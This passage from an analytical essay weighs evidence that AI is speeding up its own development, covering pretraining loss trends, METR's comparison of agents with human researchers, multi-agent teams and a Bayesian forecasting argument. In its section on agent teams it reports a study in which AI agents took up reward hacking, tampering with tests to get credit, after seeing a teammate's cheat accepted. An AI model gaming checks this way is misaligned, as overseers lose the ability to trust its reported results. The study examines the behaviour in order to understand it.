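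In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because the company was late in getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning. On this view, each company's rate of improvement doubled once, and neither doubling had much to do with AI improving AI. This explanation is simple and fits the public data, so the speed-up at Anthropic is better established than its cause.

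Google DeepMind's experience is another reason for caution. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than his remark because it rests on measurements over time, unless much changed in the few weeks between them.

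### The fall in OpenAI's loss

The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up far more than progress on any index of tests. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

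OpenAI credits this progress mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a smaller extent to automation, though it looks like the start of an intelligence explosion. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, explains that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. The loss figures fit this account well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A company catching up after a delay will improve quickly for a while, whether or not AI is helping.

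The measurement may also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that such flaws explain the fall. Microsoft has since tested one of its models on the same data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company has reached a similar level.

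The fall in the loss is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself. It is better evidence against the idea, which many people held in 2025, that pretraining had stalled. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics. The comparison is not exact, because mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments, but testing an idea about training requires them.

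### How well AI agents do research on their own

METR directly compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money on the same research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. A 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs about $2,400 at $150 an hour, and METR rounds this to $2,500. It let six AI models start from a version that volunteers had refined, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. A person would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

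METR summarises the result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best agents were already better value than people on small jobs, but worse on larger ones. Stronger models have come out since. METR (2026) also explains why there are so few comparisons like this. Most tests of AI research ability use textbook problems, and either have no human results for comparison or only have results from people given 8 or 40 hours. Good experiments on how productive researchers would be without AI are also very hard to run.

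Methods that greatly improve large models may show little benefit on small ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a hypothetical method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If many of the best methods are like this, an AI would need large, slow experiments to find them, which would hold back an intelligence explosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so their estimates already reflect most of the difficulty, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

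AI systems thus help to improve AI, mostly by assisting human researchers, and the help is probably large enough to matter at one leading company. That is more than Caplan saw among clever people. The process is not yet self-sustaining, because people still choose most of the research and a one-time doubling of speed need not lead to another. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. The speed-up also surprised some specialists. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

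### Teams of AI agents

Linking human minds has brought smaller gains than many people hoped, which raises the question of how much linking machines would help. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, to pursue a goal. Anthropic has analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, which is more than the number of research staff at almost any human organisation.

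Whether a team beats one agent depends mostly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. This work is easy to divide because one agent can look into revenue while another looks into costs. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The agents used up their budget on messages, and none of them could see the whole plan.

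Adding agents also tended to bring little benefit, or even do harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems alone. Agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their results, multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when there was a coordinator.

Human groups have similar troubles, but shared mistakes are a bigger problem among copies of one model. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the guesses of even a million copies is only as accurate as averaging 1.25 independent guesses. Mixing different models would help, though models trained on much the same text may share many errors too.

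A network of AI agents that produces thousands of results is of little use if nobody can tell which ones are honest, and cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the test. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

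Linking agents together helps most when their work can be checked, as with the human groups that unscrambled words. When Lean can verify each step of a proof, a thousand agents can search at once, and a mistake or a cheat by one of them does little harm. Without such a check, a crowd of agents has much the same weaknesses as a crowd of people. So far, machines seem to have gained more from improvements to each model than from linking models together. This gives some support to sceptics who expect little from networks of minds, but developers have never had to rely on networks alone.

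### How far the lack of a smart pill should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let "hard" mean that nobody will build a superintelligence before 2050, even at today's level of spending. The evidence is that no drug or network has made people much smarter. Then

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if hard ÷ chance of the evidence if not hard)

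As an illustration with invented numbers, someone might start at even odds on whether superintelligence is hard. They put the chance that people would have found no great enhancement by now at 95% if superintelligence is hard and 80% if it is not. Since people have found none, the odds become 95 to 80, and their belief that superintelligence is hard rises from 50% to 54%. If they replace the 80% with 20%, the odds become 95 to 20 and the belief rises to 83%.

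The whole disagreement is about the second number, the chance of seeing no enhancement if machines are easy to improve. A simple model shows where it might come from. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that brains and machines are equally hard to improve. If they are, and machines are easy to improve, then brains are too, and people would have had only a 20% chance of missing the opportunity. If they are not, the lack of enhancement is 95% likely however easy machines are to improve. The second number is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 95%, or 80%.

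| Chance that the difficulty is shared | Chance of no enhancement if superintelligence is not hard | Belief that it is hard, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 62% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% |

Most of what held back smart drugs does not affect computer programs, so the upper rows are more realistic than the lower ones. The assumed 20% chance of missing an easy enhancement also favors the argument, because a few hundred trials could easily miss a rare drug. If that chance were 50%, even someone certain that the difficulty is shared should move only to 66%.

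Before computers, the difficulty of improving brains was nearly the only evidence about how hard it is to raise intelligence. The record of machines since then weakens the analogy between the two. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that brains and machines share the same difficulty and that they don't, then learns that machines have so far been easy to improve with enough money. In that case, people would have had a 20% chance of remaining without a great enhancement if the difficulty were shared, and a 95% chance if it were separate. Since people do remain without one, this person's belief in a shared difficulty should fall from 50% to 20 ÷ (20 + 95), or about 17%.

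Direct evidence also tends to be more precise. A buyer estimating a used car's running costs might start from a neighbour's, but will mostly disregard them after seeing the repair bills for the car itself. When two estimates have independent errors, the best way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose the record of brains suggests superintelligence is 60 years away, give or take 20, and trends in AI suggest 10 years, give or take 5. The weights are 1/400 and 1/25, so the record of brains gets about 6% of the total weight, and the combined estimate is about 13 years.

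A sceptic may reasonably trust the trends less than that. AI has learned mostly from what people have written, so it may have been catching up with human knowledge, and progress could slow where there is nothing left to copy. The Riemann proof shows that models can go beyond human knowledge when a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't check much of what people do. Widening the error on the AI estimate from 5 years to 15 for this reason gives the brains a weight of 36% and moves the combined estimate to 28 years.
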